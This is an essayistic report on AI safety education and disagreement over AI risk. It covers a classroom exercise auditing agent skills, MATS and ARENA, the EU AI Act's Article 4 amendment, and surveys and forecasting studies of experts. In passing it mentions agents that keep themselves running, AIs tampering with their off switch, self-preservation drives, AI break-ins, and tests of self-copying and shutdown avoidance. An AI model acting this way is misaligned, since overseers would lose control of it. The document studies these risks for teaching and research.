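Students first worked alone on a four-step worksheet. They identified the parts of a skill, found what it allowed the agent to do, explained how that could hurt the user, and recommended approving it, rejecting it or requiring changes. They also had to say what would be different if someone gave the agent the same instructions once, as a normal request. They then ran a security scanner, which flagged one problem in each skill. They could revise their recommendation before discussing it in small groups and then with the whole class.

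The order is sensible, because someone who sees the scanner's answer first has little reason to look for herself. The worksheet's third option, "require changes", is also a good idea. A student who could only approve or reject might appear careful by rejecting everything, but to require changes she has to find the exact instruction that needs fixing.

In class, students tended to find nothing wrong with the script and conclude that the skill was safe. Eleven of the 22 students answered surveys before and after the activity. Beforehand, seven said they would rely on other people's judgment of a new tool, such as reviews or where it came from, and only one mentioned reading a skill's instructions. Afterwards, six said that checking a skill means checking how the agent behaves as well as how the code runs. One wrote that code can be "completely harmless" while the instructions define dangerous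 behaviour.

The students' confidence rose on all four questions. On a five-point scale, their average rating rose from 2.7 to 4.2 for being able to apply an audit workflow, and from 3.3 to 4.4 for deciding what should happen before someone installs a skill. Beforehand, three agreed with the first statement and six with the second. Afterwards, all 11 agreed with both. Ten said the scanner had added something to their own inspection. One, for instance, had seen the setting that kept the agent running but hadn't realised what it did.

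Wen and colleagues call this confidence, not learning. Half the students didn't respond, the same instructor taught everyone, and there was no comparison group. They also cite research in which professional developers overestimated their knowledge of security. The students' worksheets would have been better evidence, because every student wrote a recommendation before and after using the scanner, but the researchers didn't collect them as data. They plan to do so in a larger study, and to test students on skills they haven't seen before.

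The examples also need more variety. All three skills are useful, have clean code, and become acceptable with one change, so a student could have written "require changes" every time and been right without understanding any of them. Wen and colleagues suggest adding skills with risky code. I'd also add one that is safe as it stands and one that no change could make acceptable. I'd include a problem that the scanner misses too, so that students learn not to rely on it.

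Despite these limits, the activity would suit both camps. The three risks come from a list by OWASP, a software security non-profit, which classes the background reminder under "rogue agents". Proponents will recognise the problem of an agent that keeps itself running, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would recognise their own advice to give a system only the access its task requires. Students can learn to remove the permission without agreeing on what a much more capable agent would do with it.

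### MATS and ARENA

People who want to work on AI safety full time usually need more than two class sessions. Some graduates of introductory courses such as BlueDot Impact's go on to specialist programmes, of which MATS and ARENA are among the best known.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches engineering to about 30 people at a time in London. For four or five weeks, they work through exercises in pairs. They build a small language model, then learn interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), reinforcement learning (training by reward) and how to design tests of dangerous behaviour. They finish with their own project. Applicants must be able to program and know some mathematics, and the organisers test their coding before admitting them. The exercises are free online, so sceptics who want better software testing can use them too.

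MATS, which began as the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, teaches research by apprenticeship. Fellows work with a mentor on a project for about 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, and some continue for another six months or more. The programme planned for about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026. It has no single syllabus. Mentors come from universities, non-profits, government institutes and AI companies, and they largely choose their own fellows, sometimes by setting applicants a research problem that takes many hours. This probably selects people who are good at research, but it also means that what a fellow learns depends on which risks their mentor thinks matter.

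In 2025 Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, looked for current information on the 292 people who had finished the program before that year. He found it for 242 of them, and judged that 80% worked on AI safety and 10% on making AI more capable. Among those in safety, 34% worked at non-profits, 27% at companies, 18% independently, 15% at universities and 6% in government.

These figures are impressive for a programme that wants to recruit researchers. They don't show how much MATS contributed, because people who win a competitive place in AI safety were already likely to work in it. The missing 50 may also have left the field more often than the others, and MATS staff decided what counted as safety. A fairer estimate would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. The figures also don't show what the fellows know. Knowledge is a concern for developers in general, since most of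 the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* hadn't heard of instrumental convergence.

### Whether safety training feeds the companies

Critics who want to stop the most advanced AI research object that these programmes supply talent to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose work they believe puts everyone's lives at risk. Safety researchers can make a model more useful as well as safer, and their presence at a company reassures politicians and customers. They may also become less willing to criticise an employer that pays them very well.

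The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about safety did much to develop the method, which then helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people wanted to use. The money that followed sped up the race. Paul Christiano, one of those researchers, replied in 2023 that companies would have found a similar method anyway, and that the work was worth doing as a step towards harder alignment problems.

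Defenders of the programmes say that somebody has to make these models safe while companies are building them, and that outsiders can't examine models they have no access to. Insiders can also warn the public, and people listened to Jacob Coxon largely because he had worked at the companies he accused. But his case also supports the critics, since he left over what he saw as the companies' recklessness.

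Kidd's figures limit how far the objection applies. If 27% of the safety workers are at companies, they make up a little over a fifth of all the alumni he traced, and some of those companies are small start-ups that only study safety. But a few very good researchers could still matter a great deal to a company, for better or worse.

I think the objection is strongest against people who improve products in the name of safety, and weakest against those who test models for dangerous behaviour and can publish what they find. A programme could help applicants judge by listing where its graduates work and what they do there, and by inviting both someone who works for an AI company and someone who refuses to, to speak together.

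### Article 4 of the EU AI Act

Universities and fellowships reach people who choose to attend. The EU has tried to reach everyone who works with AI through Article 4 of its AI Act, which puts a duty on their employers.

The first version of the duty applied from 2 February 2025. According to Data Protection Report's *AI literacy* (2025), it covered providers and deployers of AI systems. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. A deployer uses one at work. So the duty applied to a laboratory with thousands of engineers and to a bakery that answers customers with a chatbot. Providers and deployers had to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and anyone else operating AI for them.

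The Act didn't define "sufficient". In *AI literacy questions and answers*, the European Commission let organisations adapt their approach to the systems they used and didn't require formal training in every case. But it warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions might be "ineffective and insufficient".

On 19 November 2025, less than ten months after companies' AI literacy duty began, the European Commission proposed to drop it. It argued that a single rule didn't suit every kind of organisation and burdened small firms in particular. Governments and the Commission would take over the obligation, but would only have to encourage companies to train people. The law firm William Fry compared the existing and proposed texts in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) and concluded that AI literacy "would no longer be a legal obligation" for companies.

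In January 2026 the EU's two data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), objected and recommended keeping the duty on companies. They said any new task for governments should "complement, not replace" the responsibilities of the organisations that develop and use AI.

The Council, where national governments sit, sided with the Commission in preferring encouragement. It adopted its position on 13 March, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Parliament wanted to keep a binding duty, though a milder one. The law firm A&O Shearman called this "a genuine split" and noted that Parliament's text would not require companies to guarantee anyone's level of literacy. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that members approved their position on the whole package by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions.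 Because the vote covered many changes at once, it doesn't show how many members cared about staff training.

Negotiators reached a compromise in May that was close to Parliament's version. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports. The new Article 4, in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), says that providers and deployers

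> "shall take measures to support the development of AI literacy of their staff"

and of other people who operate and use AI systems for them. Companies have to consider what those people already know, where they will use the system and whom they will use it on. The article then adds that companies needn't "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy" in any one person.

Lawyers call this an obligation of means, which requires an effort rather than a result. The old version also required only a company's best effort, but that effort had to be aimed at making sure staff knew enough, so an inspector could have asked whether they did. Under the new version, she can ask what the company did to help them learn, and a company may have complied even if its staff are still poorly informed. The official reasons for the new text repeat much of the Commission's case against a duty, including the burden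 on smaller firms, but still conclude that companies should keep one.

Governments and the Commission must also support companies' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. Those examples will matter a lot because many firms will probably copy them. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed the survival of Article 4, but it offers AI courses and so benefits from a rule that leads employers to seek them.

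Article 4 does not require any teaching on catastrophic risk. The Act's definition of AI literacy includes "awareness about the opportunities and risks of AI and possible harm it can cause", according to Eduverse's copy of the amended Act, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. A company could teach loss of control under that definition, but it could also comply with a course on privacy and invented facts. The Act defines "systemic risk", which covers serious effects on public health, safety or society from the most capable models, but Article 4 doesn't mention it. The suggested sources are also unlikely to add catastrophic risk. The official reasons point to the literacy framework for primary and secondary schools, whose draft had no competence on loss of control.

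Article 4 is also poorly suited to the people who most need to know how advanced AI can fail. It concerns "the operation and use" of AI systems, and it isn't clear that this covers a researcher who only trains new models. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. An engineer who runs closed tests on an unreleased model may therefore fall outside Article 4, even though the July break-in began in a test of that kind.

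Other parts of the Act require companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from their most powerful models. Companies therefore need at least some staff who understand those risks, but one expert team can be enough. The engineer who connects the agent to the company's email may never have met that team, and she wouldn't learn from a half-hour privacy course when to consult it.

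## Whether more knowledge brings sceptics and proponents together

If the engineer meets the expert team and spends a year reading everything they have read, she will know better when to ask for help. She may still disagree with them about whether AI could escape human control, although people in both camps often assume the other side would change its mind if it knew more.

### The deficit model and its record

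The deficit model is the assumption that people will support science more once they learn more about it. Social scientists coined the term to criticise campaigns based on that assumption.

The model has a poor record, but it has some support. In 2008 Nick Allum and colleagues combined 193 national surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more textbook science had slightly more favourable attitudes to science in general. The pattern was different for climate change, a politically divisive subject. In 2012 Dan Kahan and colleagues tested about 1,500 Americans on science and numeracy and asked them how risky climate change was. The people with the highest scores were not the most worried but the most divided, with those who favoured equality and collective action on one side and those who favoured hierarchy and free markets on the other. Skill with evidence may have helped people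 defend what their group already believed.

Information can change people's minds when it answers their particular reasons. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that offered evidence against their own version of it. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. But the chatbot could draw on records because conspiracy theories usually concern past events, and no such records exist for superintelligence.

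In the AI debate, the proponents' version of the deficit model is Roman Yampolskiy's claim that study removes doubt, and the sceptics' version was the 2009 panel's plan to explain why scientists felt comfortable. Both versions reappeared after a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts gave a much higher chance of extinction than skilled generalist forecasters did. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that some readers suspected the forecasters hadn't taken in the arguments for AI risk, while others suspected the experts had spent too much time with people who agreed with them. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted to something like the second problem. He had "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent advances were hype, and wasn't ready to argue with them.

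### What 111 AI experts knew

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field, then on an AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers. About 10%, or 111 people, replied. Field asked them how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements.

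Among those who answered, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a researcher can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want her colleagues to work on it.

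Field found that 63% of the experts surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. The abstract overstates the gap by reporting that only 21% "had heard of" it, when the body of the paper gives 21% as the share who knew it well or fairly well. The survey therefore doesn't show that most experts had never come across the term.

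Only 37% of the experts knew even a little about the term "instrumental convergence", but just over half agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Some had apparently reached a similar conclusion without knowing the term, so not knowing it also doesn't show that an expert had never come across the idea.

Experts who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was -0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in opinion. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI that is more capable than they are), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the other experts.

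Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

### Why the correlation proves little

A student who is already worried about AI may learn about instrumental convergence from a book, while her friend, who finds such worries silly, reads something else. If a researcher surveyed both a year later, the worried student would know more terms, even if the book had not changed her mind. Field surveyed each person only once, so the results can't distinguish this explanation, in which concern leads people to learn more, from the deficit model.

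A few safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation. They made up 9% of the sample, and most came from the same fellowship as Field. Probably only seven of them rated the statements, because each of their nine average scores matches a whole number divided by seven. They were far less likely than the others to think the risks overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

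An invented example shows how seven people can create a correlation. The example starts with 80 ordinary researchers whose familiarity with instrumental convergence is unrelated to their opinions. Their familiarity averages 1 out of 4 (standard deviation 1.2), and their agreement that the risks are overstated averages 3.3 out of 5 (standard deviation 1.1). Adding seven safety researchers who all know the term well, and whose agreement averages 1.57, produces a correlation of about -0.23 across all 87 people. Field's correlation may not have arisen this way, but it would be easy to check by recalculating it without the safety researchers.

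The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine learning, especially harder topics such as Markov random fields, which model how many uncertain quantities depend on one another. Sceptics could therefore reply that if a lack of knowledge explains why academics doubt the danger, it could equally explain why safety researchers fear it. Neither conclusion follows, because people learn what their work requires, and someone who studies hypothetical future systems may seldom need Markov random fields.

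The response rate was also low, and people who already cared about AI safety were probably more likely to spend ten minutes on a survey about it, so the 77% may be too high for the field as a whole.

Field's reading experiment is a better test of cause and effect because it randomly assigned each expert one of four short passages to read. One, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, summarised the worry about alignment. Another was from Bill Joy's warning about dangerous technologies, and a third from Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Experts rated the nine statements before and after reading.

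Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough for Field to rule out chance. Field takes the similar reactions to such different passages as a sign that experts have firm worldviews, but the result doesn't justify that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. Five minutes is also very little time to change a professional's mind.

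The experts' written comments are more informative than their scores. One objected that the passage made a prediction by extending a line on a graph, when growth might level off. Another thought the real misconception was that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from slow damage, such as rising inequality. Both had understood what they read, so a glossary of safety terms would not have answered their objections.

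### What researchers said to Vael Gates

The nine statements in Field's survey are based on interviews that Vael Gates conducted in 2022 with around 100 AI researchers about their views on AI risk. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked for their response. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to pick out the main objections, and turned the nine most common into statements that people could rate. Examples include "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" and the claim that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own.

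These researchers had just heard the case for concern, and many still had an objection. More information would help with some objections. Someone who says that people can always switch an AI off may not have considered that an agent can gain from tampering with the switch, as in the example of the used car. Once she has, she can decide whether developers could prevent it. But the claim that AGI is too far away is a forecast, which a proponent can't correct by explaining a concept.

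Gates also found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. This fits Field's finding that experts rated the passage by Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, the most convincing of the four. These findings are useful for choosing readings for engineers, but people can enjoy a text and find it plausible without changing their opinion, as most of Field's readers apparently did.

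### A larger survey with a broader question

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found even less support for the deficit model. In autumn 2019 they surveyed 524 researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences, and 284 of them answered questions about AI safety. These respondents rated their familiarity with the subject from 0 to 4, then rated how much priority the field should give it, from -2 (much less) to 2 (much more).

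Each extra point of familiarity with AI safety went with 0.10 points more priority for it (standard error 0.049), or 0.086 points (standard error 0.047) after controlling for gender, location and workplace. Neither result was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Even taken at face value, the first figure means that someone who had worked on AI safety would give it only 0.4 points more priority than someone hearing of it for the first time, who would already be at about 0.7, close to "more". Overall, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority.

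In that survey, Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A sceptic could want much more of that, for example so that driverless cars stop at red lights, without worrying about extinction. The survey therefore shows that people can agree on reliability without having studied safety, but it doesn't test whether studying it makes them fear catastrophe. Familiarity did predict support for one precaution, in which institutions discuss the possible harms of research before publishing it.

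### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much more intensive test of the deficit model. In April and May 2023, the institute, which studies how people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to state each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their views.

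Nine of the 11 sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the other two were experts. All of them had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 proponents were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. The organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

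The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material making the case for AI risk. Most of them also attended sessions where they could question experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy (the grant-maker that paid for the project) and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", events in the next few years that would change their estimates. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median proponent 31.

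Rosenberg and colleagues mainly asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this more narrowly than most people would, as extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and comfortable would not count.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median proponent |
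| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several severe harms from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

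The gap on the main question narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because six proponents lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six gave the response of governments and the public as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were taking AI more seriously than these three had expected. Only one of the six cited something that sounds like learning from evidence, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Their median rose slightly, while their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

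The Institute made agreement less likely by choosing sceptics who had already taken part in a tournament that rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, and who had still put the risk below 1%. Sceptics who had never studied the subject might have changed their estimates more. The project had 22 participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how much their estimates would have changed without the discussions.

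The project is still strong evidence against the idea that the camps disagree only because they haven't listened to each other. Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, during the project and in later surveys. Their understanding wasn't perfect, though. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the proponents' arguments left out the proponents' own first one, that humanity survives only if many things go right, some of which seem unlikely.

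Learning to state an opponent's case may be a more realistic goal than changing their mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their opponents on subjects other than AI risk. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. The scholars rarely abandoned their theories, but they often came to understand better when each theory holds.

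### Waiting for events

If sceptics and proponents disagreed mainly about the next few years, they could wait and see who was right. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers might change people's minds, and then estimated how much difference the best ones would make.

Resolving a good crux can still leave most of the disagreement in place. Suppose a proponent puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event by 2030. If it happens, she will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will rise to 29.7%. Suppose a sceptic starts at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of an alarming event. If it happens, he will rise to 3.37%, more than triple his original estimate but still far below hers. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, at least half of the people in each group had a crux at least roughly as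 informative as these.

One of the best questions for narrowing the gap was whether METR, or a similar group, would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants' answers implied that knowing the result would reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to about 21.5. Sceptics wanted demonstrations of this kind because they gave little weight to theory. Proponents would worry less if years of progress passed without one. The Hugging Face break-in doesn't settle the question, because an AI would have to do more than break into a company's servers.

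AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, and progress in many of its capabilities, turned out to be weak cruxes. A course that spends most of its time on the latest AI test scores may therefore teach students a lot and still leave sceptics and proponents as far apart as before.

Past forecasts don't show which camp to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute checked 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025, and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate and had both underestimated AI progress. For example, the superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but a Google DeepMind system reached that standard in July 2025. Questions about 2030 will test forecasters over a longer period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did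 forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers hope to learn whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk.

### Different starting points

Reasonable people can learn the same fact and end up further apart. Suppose researchers make a discovery that is ten times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, like the median sceptic, should raise it to about 1%, and someone who had put it at 25%, like the median proponent, should raise it to about 77%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap has grown from 25 points to 76. Reassuring evidence of the same strength would instead bring the proponent down from 25% to about 3% and nearly close the gap.

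The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start with the same assumptions and each knows the other's estimate. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* gives the standard reply, that real people rarely start with the same assumptions. The sceptics and proponents in the Institute's project started with different ones. Sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the sudden extinction of a widespread species unlikely. Proponents began from the example of humans, a more intelligent species whose arrival wiped out large mammals on most continents.

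Both starting points are historical facts. The dispute is over which history AI resembles, and studying either one in more detail won't settle it. For example, students could learn everything about the mammoth without learning whether people are now in a similar position.

Both groups thought AI would outperform people at most economically relevant work by 2100, but they also disagreed about how soon it would be far more capable than humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Their risk estimates over a thousand years were much closer, at 30% and 40%, but only for a broad list of harms that included very low wellbeing and the loss of half the population.

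One of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because participants would take such a change as a sign of important new information. Relying on peers is sensible when nobody can check everything personally, but it also means that a lesson may have little effect on a student whose trusted colleagues all disagree with it.

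### Who has to prove what

Proponents gave more weight to arguments with several theoretical steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments predict much. This may be a difference in temperament, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary offered a simpler explanation. AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so sceptics can point to the historical record, whereas proponents need several steps to explain why the future will be different.

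Another reader accepted this but thought it counted against the proponents. He argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade the superforecasters, who were chosen for their record of good forecasts. If it were sound, he would have expected them to raise their estimates to at least 1 or 2%.

The strength of that objection depends on whether catastrophe or survival needs the long chain of events. If catastrophe requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five independent safeguards to hold, each with a 90% chance, all five hold 59% of the time, and the probability of catastrophe is 41%. A sceptic who uses the first calculation and a proponent who uses the second could agree about every engineering detail and still give very different estimates of the risk. The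 proponents' argument that survival needs many things to go right, which the sceptics' summary omits, supports the second calculation.

People may also mean different things by a risk. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET, uses the example of a die you can't fully inspect, with a star on one side and possibly on three others. If someone asks how confident you are that a star will come up, you could reasonably answer one in six, counting only the side you know about. If she asks whether a star could come up, you might say four in six, counting every side you can't rule out. Sceptics who want evidence before they fear AI are close to the first answer, and proponents who want proof of safety before anyone builds it are close to the second. More knowledge would help if it showed whether one of the uncertain sides has a star. Until then, somebody has to decide which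 answer should guide policy, and that depends on how bad a star would be.

### When the number isn't the disagreement

Many of the Institute's sceptics thought the risk was too large to ignore. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ depending on whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, because both were far too high. Calling these people sceptics because of their estimates may wrongly suggest that they oppose strict rules on AI.

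Field's respondents also agreed on some priorities despite their different estimates. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time. People in industry disagreed even more firmly than safety researchers did, although they were the most likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated.

People who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe may still disagree about what to do. Two students may read the same books and both settle on a 5% chance. If one of them has a mother with a disease that AI might help to cure, she may oppose a ten-year pause that her classmate supports. They could learn more about how likely the cure is and whether a pause would work, but they can't look up how much danger to strangers and future generations is worth accepting for her mother's sake.
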